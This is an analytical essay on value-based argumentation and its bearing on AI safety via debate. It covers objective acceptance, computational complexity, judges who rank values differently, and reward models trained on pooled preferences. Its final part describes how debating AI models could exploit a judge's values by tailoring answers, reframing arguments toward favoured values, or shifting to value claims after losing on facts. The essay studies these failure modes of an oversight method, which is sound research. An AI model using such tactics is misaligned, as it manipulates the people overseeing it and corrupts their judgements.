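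Bench-Capon modelled this case several times, and the versions differ in what is objectively accepted. Bench-Capon's 2002 paper uses six arguments and a different pattern of attacks. The duty to compensate Carla stands under both rankings, and Hal's unconditional right to save himself is indefensible. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, one argument drops out and both conclusions depend on the ranking. *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, by Dunne and Bench-Capon, uses four arguments. It is then objectively accepted that Hal may take the insulin, because he will certainly die without it while the danger to Carla is only potential. He has to replace it only if property ranks first.

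In one model, Hal must compensate Carla under every ranking of values, while in the other two it depends on the ranking. All three use the same values, life and property, but they reflect different views of which arguments to include and which attack which. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use objective acceptance as a neutral test, because people are likely to disagree about the arguments and attacks as well as the ranking.

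### Facts rank first

In the final stage of Hal's case, everyone must rank fact first, so even a judge who puts life above property has to accept G as an answer to F. An argument is then objectively accepted if it is accepted under every ordering of the remaining values.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon base the rule on a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, so what someone wants has no bearing on how much insulin Carla owns. But when people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their wishes. Many futures are possible, and reasonable people can want different ones.

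Uncertain facts are harder to deal with. Suppose someone adds argument H, that Carla does not have enough insulin. G and H attack each other and both carry the value of fact, so no ranking can decide between them. A judge who puts property first accepts A either way, because C answers F. A judge who puts life first now has two defensible positions. One includes G and A, and the other includes H and F and rejects A. So A is objectively accepted only on the assumption that G is true.

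Bench-Capon concludes that an argument can persuade a determined opponent only if it holds under every ranking of values and however the disputed facts turn out. Otherwise the opponent can choose to believe whichever version of the facts suits them. He therefore recommends settling the facts first.

That is sensible advice, but the model makes it too easy to create a deadlock because it can't represent how strong the evidence is. If Carla's doctor delivered a box of insulin that morning and a stranger guesses that she has run out, G and H still attack each other on equal terms, though a real judge would usually believe the doctor.

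### Agreement for different reasons

Judges can also agree on what to do without accepting any of the same reasons for it. Suppose that a city is again considering street cameras, and there are two arguments in favour, each with one objection:

- **x₁** (S): Cameras help the police stop assaults.
- **y₁** (E), which attacks x₁: To stop assaults, the city has to pay people to watch the screens.
- **x₂** (E): Cameras allow the city to save money on night patrols.
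- **y₂** (S), which attacks x₂: With fewer patrols, help takes longer to arrive.

The arguments x₁ and x₂ both support installing the cameras, and y₁ and y₂ are the respective objections to them. If safety ranks above economy, y₁ fails to defeat x₁, but y₂ defeats x₂. If economy ranks above safety, the reverse happens. The conclusion that the cameras should be installed is robust because at least one argument for it is accepted under every ranking. But neither x₁ nor x₂ is objectively accepted, which would require the same argument to be accepted under every ranking. Only the two objections meet that standard, since nothing attacks them.

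A conclusion can hold under every ranking of values even if no single argument for it does. A test that looks only for objectively accepted arguments would miss such a conclusion. To find it, one has to check under each ranking whether at least one argument for it stands.

Logicians have studied a similar pattern, called "floating conclusions" in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, in which two arguments defeat each other but each leads to a further argument with the same conclusion. Some formal systems accept the conclusion because it follows whichever side wins. Others reject it because they discard both lines of reasoning at the point of conflict. The case for accepting the conclusion seems stronger when judges rank values differently, because each judge has decided which argument is better and none has to rely on an argument that might turn out to be false.

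Still, this kind of agreement may be narrow. The judge who accepts x₁ wants staff to watch the screens and the patrols to continue, while the judge who accepts x₂ wants to cut the patrols and probably wouldn't pay for the staff. Both say yes to "Should the city install cameras?", but they would disagree about how to run them.

The agreement also doesn't extend to a judge who ranks safety and economy equally. For this judge, both objections succeed and neither argument for the cameras stands, even though judges who rank either value above the other support the cameras. Objectively accepted arguments can fail in the same way, because "every ranking" means every ranking without ties. In the second stage of Hal's case, A stands whether life or property ranks first, but falls if the two are equal, because all the attacks then succeed.

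The categories also ignore how widespread the agreement is. In the original street camera example, argument a is accepted under five rankings and argument b under only one, but both are classed as "subjectively accepted". In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) propose a graded measure for groups that need only enough agreement to act. Two people's positions are similar to the extent that they accept and reject the same arguments. The group's degree of agreement is the average similarity between its members' positions and the best available compromise. They also define a minimum version, which chooses the compromise that is best for the least satisfied member.

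One of their examples has the same pattern of attacks as the street cameras. With one judge for each of the six street camera rankings, their measure gives an average agreement of about 0.79 and a minimum of 0.5. If the group cares only about argument a, the average is 5/6, but the minimum is 0 because at least one judge must completely disagree with the result. The average therefore depends on how many people hold each ranking, whereas objective acceptance doesn't.

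### The cost of checking

The obvious way to test whether an argument is objectively accepted is to try every ranking. Checking one ranking is quick, but k values have k! rankings. Ten values have about 3.6 million rankings and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, which would take roughly 77,000 years to check at a million per second. Kim and colleagues call the method impractical even for ten values, which seems too pessimistic for a small graph. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values, in which case trying every ranking works well.

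Dunne and Bench-Capon showed that deciding whether an argument is subjectively accepted is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in general. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is a ranking of values, because anyone can delete the attacks that fail under it and confirm that the argument stands. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and packing problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades.

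Deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete. A "no" answer can be checked quickly, given a ranking under which the argument is not accepted, but no comparably short proof of "yes" is known that works for every graph. So one judge's ranking can be enough to refute a claim of objective acceptance, but confirming the claim may require checking an enormous number of rankings.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dispute about values. In the puzzle, one has to make each of several letters true or false so that every clause on a list, such as "p or q or not r", has at least one part that holds. The translation works as follows:

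1. For each letter, build a cycle of four arguments with two alternating values, one standing for "true" and the other for "false". Whichever value ranks higher has both its arguments accepted, so a ranking makes a choice for every letter.
2. For each clause, add an argument that falls if the choices make any part of the clause hold and the values of those choices outrank the clause's own.
3. Let all the clause arguments attack one final argument, which has the same value as they do.

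The final argument is accepted only if every clause argument is rejected, so it is subjectively accepted exactly when the puzzle has a solution. To prove the result for objective acceptance, Dunne and Bench-Capon add an argument that has the same value as the final argument and is attacked by it. This new argument is objectively accepted exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

A more specific question is whether one disagreement about values is decisive. A pair of values is *critical* for an argument if the argument stands under some ranking that puts the first above the second, but under no ranking that puts the second above the first. In the street camera example, privacy over safety is critical for b. Finding a critical pair would be useful because it identifies a disagreement that has to go one way for the argument to stand. But deciding whether a pair is critical is harder still in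 the worst case, since it requires both finding one ranking that works and proving that no ranking with the opposite order does.

Deciding which arguments are accepted is trivial when no argument attacks another with the same value. Every argument is then subjectively accepted, and only those that nothing attacks are objectively accepted. Kim and colleagues found efficient algorithms under two less severe restrictions on the graph.

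The first restriction is that no value may belong to more than two arguments, and the arguments must split into two groups with attacks only between the groups. A debate between two sides will often have such groups, because debaters don't normally attack their own arguments. The street camera example meets both conditions. To test whether a is objectively accepted, we remove every argument that shares its value, which here is only a itself, and check whether any of its attackers is then accepted under some ranking. Since b is accepted when economy ranks above privacy, a is not objectively accepted.

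Dropping either part of the restriction makes the problem hard. If a value can belong to three arguments, the problem is hard even when the graph of attacks is a tree. If each value belongs to at most two arguments but the arguments are not divided into camps, it is hard even when only one attack in the graph is between arguments with the same value. Researchers had conjectured that this second case would be easy.

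The other restriction allows algorithms whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. If two arguments are linked whenever one attacks the other or they share a value, the resulting graph must have bounded *treewidth*, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Arguments with the same value are all linked to one another, so the restriction rules out having many arguments for any one value. This complements the brute-force method, which handles any number of arguments as long as there are few values. Disputes with many values and several arguments for each are the most likely to be too hard for both methods.

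### New arguments, values and circumstances

Even a correct check covers only the arguments on the list. Suppose the street camera example has no d, so a is objectively accepted, and someone then points out that the cameras would drive violent crime into unlit side streets. This new argument attacks a and is also about safety, so if it goes unanswered, a is rejected under every ranking. If the new attacker had a different value, judges who put safety first would still accept a.

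The new argument does not have to attack a directly. Here d attacks c, which was defending a against b, so a loses its status. Kampik and Nieves use a principle that limits such changes. If no new argument attacks any member of an accepted set, all the members remain acceptable. For a given ranking, the judge can therefore safely ignore new arguments that attack only what the judge already rejects, but nobody can know in advance that all future arguments will be of that kind.

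The result also depends on which values count. A judge who doesn't care about money would ignore d, and would then accept a regardless of how they ranked safety and privacy. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) gives another example, in a related model where each argument belongs to a perspective. One argument isn't accepted under any priority order that includes all three perspectives, but is accepted when only some of them are active. So checking every ranking of a fixed list can miss positions that people reach by leaving something off the list.

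Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, point out that a safety argument may defeat a cost argument during an emergency but not during routine planning. They examine when such changes can be described as changes in how values are ranked, while the value labels stay the same in every context. This was possible in 54.9% of random examples with three arguments and one context, 10.5% with three arguments and two contexts, and 0.003% with five arguments and two contexts.

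These percentages are weak evidence about real disputes, because the random examples switch each attack on or off independently, whereas a real emergency would probably strengthen most safety arguments together. But whatever the percentages, an argument that stood under every ranking during an emergency may fall the following week, without any change in anyone's values, if a cost objection that failed during the emergency now succeeds.

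## What debate rewards when judges hold different rankings

The theory of debate represents the judge as a single function, H. Value-based argumentation lets us write one such function for each ranking of values, and so work out what debaters would learn from judges who disagree. The results credited to an author below come from published work, and the rest are derived here by combining the two theories.

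### A judge function for each ranking

Let H_R be the verdict of a judge with ranking R. Suppose Alice opens with an argument for her answer. The debaters then take turns replying, and each reply must defeat the previous argument under R. The judge checks each reply by comparing two values, and the first debater without a valid reply loses.

In the street camera example, Alice opens with a (cameras cut violent crime). If the judge holds E ≻ P ≻ S, Bob replies with b (cameras record everyone), Alice with c (the city deletes the footage) and Bob with d (deletion costs too much). Alice has no answer and loses. A judge with P ≻ S ≻ E doesn't count d as defeating c, so Bob can't answer c and loses. If the judge ranks safety above privacy, b doesn't defeat a, and Alice wins at once. She wins under exactly the five rankings under which a stands.

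The same is true of any graph with a strict ranking and no cycle of attacks within one value, because every line of replies then ends. An argument that nothing defeats stands, and it also wins the debate immediately. Any other argument x stands exactly when, for every y that defeats x, there is a z that stands and defeats y. The debate game has the same "for all" and "there is" pattern, so working backwards from the ends of the lines shows that Alice can answer everything Bob might say exactly when her argument stands. The judge sees only one line of replies, however large the graph is.

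Ideal play therefore returns what R accepts, on four conditions:

- **The debaters can find every relevant argument.** If neither of them thinks of d, Alice wins under all six rankings.
- **The debate is long enough.** With a limit of three statements, Alice has the last word with c, and even the judge who holds E ≻ P ≻ S approves the cameras.
- **The judge applies the ranking correctly.** This includes agreeing with the debaters about which value each argument promotes. Bodanza and Freidin's experiments leave open whether real judges do this or simply back the arguments that appeal to their favourite value.
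- **The ranking settles the matter.** H_R has no correct output for two competing proposals that promote the same value.

### Rankings that form during the exchange

H_R also assumes that the judge already has a ranking before the debate. Searle doubted that people do, and wrote that ordered preferences are "typically products of practical reason". Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, take up this point and design a dialogue that produces a ranking as it proceeds.

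A proponent begins with a set of arguments to defend, some optional arguments that may help, and some to avoid. No value yet ranks above any other, so every attack succeeds. After checking that the arguments to defend are compatible with one another, the opponent names an objection that defeats one of them and that they don't defeat in return. The proponent tries four kinds of reply, in this order:

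1. Add an optional argument that is sure to defeat the objection, because it has the same value or a value already ranked higher.
2. Rank the value of the threatened argument above the value of the objection.
3. Add an optional argument and rank its value above the objection's.
4. Add an optional argument that conflicts with the proponent's other arguments, along with whatever rankings make those conflicts harmless.

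The replies run from least to most restrictive because the proponent must defend every added argument and is bound by every ranking for the rest of the dialogue.

Suppose a city council wants to defend both a and c by installing cameras and deleting the footage. The opponent raises d, the cost of deletion. Nothing attacks d, so the council has to rank privacy above economy. The opponent can't use b, because a and c both defeat it, and the dialogue ends. The council has learned that its policy commits it to P ≻ E but lets it place safety anywhere, which agrees with the table of six rankings. In a larger example from Bench-Capon and colleagues, the proponent sets out to defend eight arguments, then adds three more and makes six comparisons among five values.

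If the proponent wins the dialogue, the final set of arguments is provably defensible under the ranking of values that the dialogue produced. If at least one ranking makes the starting arguments defensible, the proponent has a way to win. A win therefore shows that *some* ranking makes those arguments defensible, but in an AI debate they have to be defensible under the judge's own ranking.

However, the dialogue exposes a weakness in H_R. A judge who has never compared privacy with economy may decide which matters more when Bob mentions the price of the deletion system. If the debate had first raised a case in which saving money led to a serious leak of personal data, the same judge might have decided the opposite. The verdict would then depend on which arguments the judge heard first, and no fixed ranking would predict it.

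### A judge drawn at random

Now let each debate have a judge drawn from a population, in which a share μ(R) holds ranking R. If the debaters don't know who is judging, an answer x wins with probability

*W(x) = Σ μ(R), summed over all rankings R that accept x.*

An answer that rests on an objectively accepted argument has W = 1. If 30% of judges hold E ≻ P ≻ S and the remaining 70% are split in any way among the other five rankings, "install the cameras" wins 70% of the time.

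If 70% of judges accept the cameras, a debater that tries only to win should recommend them every time rather than 70% of the time, because switching to "don't install" lowers its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3. Both copies of the model learn to open with this recommendation, and they would also learn it if only 51% of judges accepted the cameras. Users see only that answer, so they can't tell that 30% of judges would reject it. The training records include the lost debates, but they don't show whether a judge rejected the cameras because of different values or by mistake.

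With three or more possible answers, every answer may have a rival that most judges prefer. Suppose the options are cameras, street lights and patrols. A third of the judges rank them in that order, a third rank them lights, patrols, cameras, and a third rank them patrols, cameras, lights. Two thirds then prefer cameras to lights, two thirds prefer lights to patrols, and two thirds prefer patrols to cameras. Whichever answer Alice gives, Bob can name one that two thirds of the judges prefer. If they have to answer simultaneously, the best either can do is choose at random, so a well-trained model's advice would be random too.

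The outcome could reflect the minority's ranking if debaters could give a conditional answer, such as "Install the cameras, unless you rank economy above privacy and privacy above safety." Irving and colleagues allow for something similar when they suggest Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. The conditional answer is correct for every judge, so it could win every debate. But a judge who has to reward "the most useful true thing" may find a plain recommendation more useful, at least when they agree with it. If the 70% vote that way, the conditional answer loses to "install".

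### Debaters who know who is judging

A debater who knows the judge's ranking can learn a separate answer for each judge. Write A(x, R) = 1 if ranking R accepts answer x, and 0 otherwise. The best achievable chances of winning are:

- ranking known: *Σ μ(R) × maxₓ A(x, R)*
- ranking hidden: *maxₓ Σ μ(R) × A(x, R)*

A debater's best chance of winning is at least as high when it knows who is judging as when it doesn't. In the street camera example, the chance is 1 with that knowledge and 0.7 without it, because the debater can argue "don't install" to the judges it would lose by arguing "install". A debater can therefore gain 0.3 by working out who is judging, and there is evidence that language models do adapt to their judges.

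Tailoring answers to each person's ranking can be harmful, depending on the decision. A traveller who likes warm weather should get a different recommendation from one who likes glaciers. But a city's residents have to make one decision about whether to have cameras, and a model doesn't help them make it by telling each resident what their own ranking supports.

Knowing the judge also changes which arguments a debater needs. In the notation of the debate game, a debater who knows the ranking can always win if

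*for every R there is an x such that for all y, H_R(q,x,y) = 1.*

A debater who doesn't know it needs

*an x such that for every R and all y, H_R(q,x,y) = 1.*

The first condition lets the debater pick an argument after seeing the judge, while the second requires one argument that works for every judge. In the example about cameras and night patrols, x₁ (cameras help stop assaults) stands for a judge who ranks safety above economy, and x₂ (cameras save money on patrols) stands for one who ranks economy above safety. Neither argument stands for both judges, so the first condition holds but the second doesn't.

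Suppose 60% of judges put safety first and 40% put economy first. A debater who knows the judge's ranking wins the case for cameras every time. One who doesn't will learn to use x₁, which persuades only the safety-first judges and so wins 60% of debates. Anyone reading the results would conclude that 40% of judges oppose the cameras, when all of them would accept some argument in favour.

Alice might try to solve this by presenting both arguments at once. Under the rules Irving and colleagues intend, this would make things worse, because a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob raised both objections, the judge who puts safety first would find that y₂ defeats x₂, the judge who puts economy first would find that y₁ defeats x₁, and Alice would lose with both judges. The rule makes sense when a debater's points are steps in one chain of reasoning, since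 a single false step breaks the chain, but not when they are independent reasons for the same conclusion.

### Learning what an unknown judge wants

Debaters could also start out ignorant of the judge and learn from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. A proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions, a responder argues against each answer, and a judge gives verdicts. The debaters know only a class of possible judges, each of which determines one correct answer to every question. The paper counts the wrong answers the proposer gives before it has learned enough.

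Debaters that simply try to win can settle on a wrong answer. In one example, the same question is asked repeatedly, and the proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. The first argument leads the judge to the correct verdict whatever the responder says, while the second leads the judge to adopt the responder's reply. If the responder always agrees with the proposer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument wins every round and never learns that its answer is wrong. The probability of starting this way is one in four.

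Such a responder seems absurd, but it is optimal if the goal is to minimise losses in the worst case, where the proposer has an irrefutable argument every time. Every responder then loses every round, so all responders tie. Lechner and colleagues propose penalising the responder only for rounds it could have won. A responder that always contradicts the proposer is then optimal, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total. Even with this fix, opposed debaters can do badly. In another example, they give wrong answers in half of the rounds in the worst case, while two debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge wants give at most one wrong answer.

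This theory assumes a single judge whose ranking the debaters don't know, so it does not fit a population of judges with different rankings. Lechner and colleagues also consider corrupted verdicts, and one could treat the majority's verdicts as correct and the minority's as corrupted, but the resulting guarantee is weak. Let d be the worst-case number of mistakes for the best non-random strategy with a reliable judge. With k corrupted verdicts, cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd, and for some classes of judges no strategy does better than a constant times kd. If 300 of 1,000 verdicts come from the minority, the bound is 4,800 mistakes even when d is 1, which is more than the total number of verdicts.

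In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, and the rate of mistakes eventually falls to the rate of corruption. Debaters, however, see only the judge's verdicts. In one example from Lechner and colleagues, cooperating debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. Corrupting an average of 300 verdicts in 1,000 can force them to make at least 450 mistakes. But that corruption is random, while people who rank values differently disagree on predictable questions, so debaters might be able to learn the pattern.

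### Judges who answer at random

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) limits the computing power of the honest debater as well as the judge, and represents human judgement as an oracle with random answers. One debater, Alice, carries out a long task step by step. When a step calls for human judgement, she states the probability that a person would say yes. The other debater, Bob, can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong, and human raters then settle that step.

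The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice excludes a study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a group of raters checks the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. Alice therefore has to predict how people will divide, and she could do the same for a question about values. An honest debater would say that 70% of judges accept the street cameras.

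The procedure can fail when a task involves more than one such question, because the oracle answers each one independently. Suppose half the population holds P ≻ S ≻ E and the other half E ≻ S ≻ P. Everyone accepts the cameras, since rejecting them requires both P ≻ S and E ≻ P, and each half holds only one of these preferences. But if Alice asks the oracle about each preference in turn, it says yes to both a quarter of the time, and the procedure then rejects cameras that every judge would approve.

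Under the theory, a question's correct answer is "yes" if the full procedure returns yes with a probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3. In between, the question has no correct answer and the theorem guarantees nothing. A 70 to 30 split in the population on the final question is just enough to give it a correct answer, but a 60 to 40 split isn't.

The procedure also must not be too sensitive to changes in the oracle's probabilities. It is *K-Lipschitz* if changing those probabilities by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × ε. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows as K², so the protocol saves effort on a T-step procedure only if K grows more slowly than √T.

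A nearly even split violates this condition. Suppose the procedure polls 101 people on whether safety matters more than privacy and goes with the majority. The majority says yes half the time if the population is evenly split, and about 73% of the time if 53% of the population says yes. A 3-point shift in the population therefore changes the probability of a yes result by 23 points, so K must be more than 7. For a poll of n people, K grows in proportion to √n, and when polling makes up most of the procedure, the saving disappears. With a 70–30 split, K = 5 is enough for a poll of any size, because small shifts rarely change the majority.

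### Narrow majorities in later protocols

Later theory again assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims, makes this assumption, so it cannot directly represent judges who disagree. It can represent them indirectly through questions about particular judges. Although "Should the city install cameras?" has no single answer, "Would judge 17 accept the cameras?" does, so Alice can use one subclaim per judge to support the claim that most judges accept the cameras.

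The size of the majority then matters again. The protocol needs arguments to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this corrected definition in July 2026, after finding that a mistake in the original had undermined their main theorem. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies must be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

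The same reasoning gives ρ = s / (s − ½) for a large population in which a share s accepts the cameras, so ρ is 3.5 for a 70% majority and 51 for a 51% majority. Alice loses on average if her argument is less stable than the protocol allows, even when her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

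*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the rule explicit. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case Alice loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single error would reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects to the argument's sensitivity instead. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, a stronger guarantee than the 2025 protocol offers.

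With d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in ρᵈ, so the debate has to run roughly ρᵈ times to catch it reliably. For three equally sensitive levels, this is about 43 runs when ρ is 3.5 and about 133,000 when it is 51. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box it can only query, so verifying narrow majorities this way would still take a lot of effort.

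It seems right that a debater can't win by claiming a majority of 50 to 49, because a city shouldn't treat so small a margin as strong support for cameras. But no one can tell from Alice's loss that the population is split, because she would have lost in the same way if she had invented the majority.

### Reward models trained on pooled verdicts

In practice, a reward model would judge most of the debates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what RLHF reward models learn when annotators disagree. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input. A common example is the identity of the person who made each comparison, because developers usually pool the data anonymously.

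These models give each answer a single score, u. Training adjusts the scores to fit the assumption that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

*e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).*

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank the answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The answer that most people prefer comes first when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three.

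Suppose a city can keep its camera footage for a month, delete it after a day, or have no cameras. Of the judges, 60% prefer these options in that order. The other 40% would most like the city to delete the footage, and would rather have no cameras than have it keep the footage. The shares of judges who prefer each policy to the others are:

| Policy | Over "keep" | Over "delete" | Over "no cameras" | Average |
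|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Delete | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No cameras | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If human judges decide each debate, "keep" beats either rival 60% of the time, and debaters learn to recommend it. A reward model that scores each answer separately ranks "delete" first, even though it fits the judges' verdicts as well as it can. Replacing the judges with the model therefore changes what the debaters learn. "Delete" may be the better compromise, but nobody chose the rule that selected it. The model would have ranked "keep" first if the comparisons had never included "no cameras".

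This problem comes from scoring answers one at a time. The predictor Irving and colleagues proposed would estimate how a human would judge a whole debate, so it could learn that "keep" beats "delete" 60% of the time.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretend that "delete" is their last choice, its average falls to 40%, "no cameras" rises to 50%, and "keep" wins with 60%.

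Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The omission is slightly more convenient for the majority but could deprive a poorer student of the chance to go to college. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They also warn that a system that catered to whoever had the strongest preferences could be dangerous.

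Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, has the model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model was not told which comparisons were which. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, which indicated that the combined data lacked information that affected the ratings.

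They then used the bottom of each range as the score, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. The best distributional model did so for 13%, but was slightly less accurate on helpfulness (66% against 68%).

A reward model of this kind could retain some information about the 30% who reject the street cameras, but it would show only that verdicts on the cameras vary. Careless judging, confusion about the facts and a different ranking of values can all produce the same spread of scores, and the model cannot distinguish between these causes.

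## How debaters can exploit a judge's values

A debater who knows the judge's ranking can win more often than one who doesn't, most simply by recommending whatever the judge already favours. It can also keep its answer but change its reasons, or the values they appeal to, to suit the judge. None of these tactics requires lying, so they can work even if debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is true.

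### Five moves

A debater who knows or can guess the judge's ranking has at least five ways to use it:

1. Argue for the answer that the judge's ranking supports, whatever the debater would otherwise have recommended.
2. Keep the answer but support it with an argument that carries the judge's favourite value, as in the example of the assaults and the night patrols.
3. Restate an argument so that it appeals to a value the judge ranks higher.
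4. After losing a point of fact, shift to a question of value that the fact doesn't settle.
5. Argue that the judge should rank the values differently.

Some of these tactics are more objectionable than others. If every judge would accept some argument for the cameras, a debater who chooses the one that matters to a particular judge only helps that judge reach a conclusion they would endorse anyway. Restating an argument is harder to assess, because the debater may be bringing out a real concern or inventing one.

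### Where to add an argument

In a 2002 paper, Bench-Capon advises people who don't like how a dispute is going that they "need not concede at this point", because they can add an argument that changes the result. The advice covers disputes with two values, in which the new argument attacks one existing argument and goes unanswered.

When every judge accepts an argument, an unanswered objection turns them all against it only if the objection has the same value as the argument. A debater can rescue an argument that every judge rejects by attacking the argument that defeats it. This works for every judge if the attack has the same value as the argument it targets, but only for some judges if it has the other value.

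Bench-Capon wrote this for anyone with a position to defend, but it is equally useful to a debater who only wants to win. A debater who knows the judge's ranking has an even easier task, because an objection only has to succeed under that ranking. With three values, the ranking determines which objections are worth making. In the street camera debate, Bob needs to defeat argument c, that the city deletes the footage after a day. If the judge ranks privacy above economy, an objection about the price of the deletion system won't defeat c, so Bob needs an argument about privacy.

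### Restating the price objection

Suppose Bob replaces argument d, that the deletion system costs too much, with d′, that affordable deletion systems leak. The new argument draws on much the same concern about what the city can afford, but its value is privacy. Since c's value is also privacy, d′ defeats c under every ranking. With c gone, only a (cameras cut violent crime) can defeat b (cameras record everyone's movements), and only when safety ranks above privacy.

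Alice may be able to reply that the system blurs faces before it stores anything, so a leak would identify nobody. This is a privacy argument too, so it would defeat d′ under every ranking and restore c. Argument c would then defeat b, and a would stand for every judge.

| Ranking | Bob objects to the price | Bob objects that cheap systems leak | Alice answers on privacy grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
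| S ≻ P ≻ E | a | a | a |
| S ≻ E ≻ P | a | a | a |
| P ≻ S ≻ E | a | b | a |
| P ≻ E ≻ S | a | b | a |
| E ≻ S ≻ P | a | a | a |
| E ≻ P ≻ S | b | b | a |

The table shows which of a and b each judge accepts. Restating the objection gets b accepted under three rankings instead of one, but if Alice can answer it, Bob does worse than he did with the objection about price. He could avoid this by raising both objections, since the price would still count against c after Alice had answered the one about leaks. But adding an objection that Alice can refute is risky under the rule that a debater loses if one of its points is flawed.

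Alice has to respond with a privacy argument or a fact showing that the systems don't leak. A safety argument would defeat d′ only for judges who rank safety above privacy, and those judges already accept the cameras. An economy argument, such as that a leak would cost the city little, wins back only the judge with the ranking E ≻ P ≻ S.

Sometimes she has no such answer. The affordable systems may really leak, with nothing to limit the damage, or Bob may save the objection for his last turn. Or her only reply may be that the city could buy a better system. That reply addresses privacy, but Bob can then object to the better system's price, and the results are again those in the first column.

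If affordable systems do leak badly, Bob has made a good objection that a judge who cares about privacy ought to hear. But a trivial leak gets the same label as a serious one. The vector model of Baroni and colleagues, which records how far an argument relies on each value, is harder to exploit this way. Suppose a judge gives privacy an importance of 0.9 and economy 0.3. If d′ relies on privacy to degree 0.1 and on economy to degree 0.8, its impact is about 0.15. If c relies on privacy to degree 0.8, its impact is about 0.42, so the attack fails. However, someone still has to decide that d′ relies on privacy to degree 0.1, and Bob will argue that the figure should be higher.

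### Moving on from a lost fact

Under the rule that facts rank first, a judge can't dismiss evidence because of a preference, but a debater can still drop a factual claim and make one about values instead. Suppose Bob tells Daniel that the kitchen camera sends its pictures to the manufacturer, and Alice quotes the manual to show that it doesn't. Bob can reply that nobody should have to rely on a manual to know who can see inside their mother's kitchen. Alice can't rebut this by quoting the manual, and Daniel, who puts privacy first, may well find it persuasive.

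Bench-Capon gives a more respectable example. In the variant of the insulin case where Carla is a pharmacist, an objector says that other diabetics may depend on the insulin Hal takes. The reply that Carla has plenty defeats this objection under any ranking of values. The objector then stops disputing how much insulin there was and argues that Hal couldn't have known, since Carla might have let her stock run down. Hal's claim that he may use other people's property to save his life, which had depended on the ranking, is now indefensible.

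Hal's ignorance is clearly relevant to whether he acted well, so a protocol that banned every such shift would exclude some good arguments. But a judge should notice that the debater has given up the original claim. Otherwise a debater can make doubtful factual claims at little risk, because it can always switch to arguing about values when one fails.

Turning a practical dispute into a moral one may also make it harder to settle. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral and economic arguments about new technologies were equally persuasive, but the moral ones could make people less willing to compromise. If the same holds for judges, a debater's moral arguments could make the judges less willing to compromise with each other, even if they don't help the debater win more often.

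### Arguing about the ranking

So far the debaters have taken the judge's ranking as given. Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist, has extended Dung's theory to include arguments for preferring one argument to another. An argument for preferring b to a attacks a's attack on b, and if it stands, a's attack no longer counts.

Suppose the judge ranks safety first, then privacy, then economy. Bob has restated his objection and Alice hasn't answered it, but a still defeats b because safety outranks privacy. Bob now argues that privacy should come first because a city can't take back leaked footage. If this argument stands, a's attack on b fails and the judge rejects the cameras. Alice replies that nobody can undo an assault either, so safety should come first. These two arguments attack each other, and the debaters need a further argument to decide between them.

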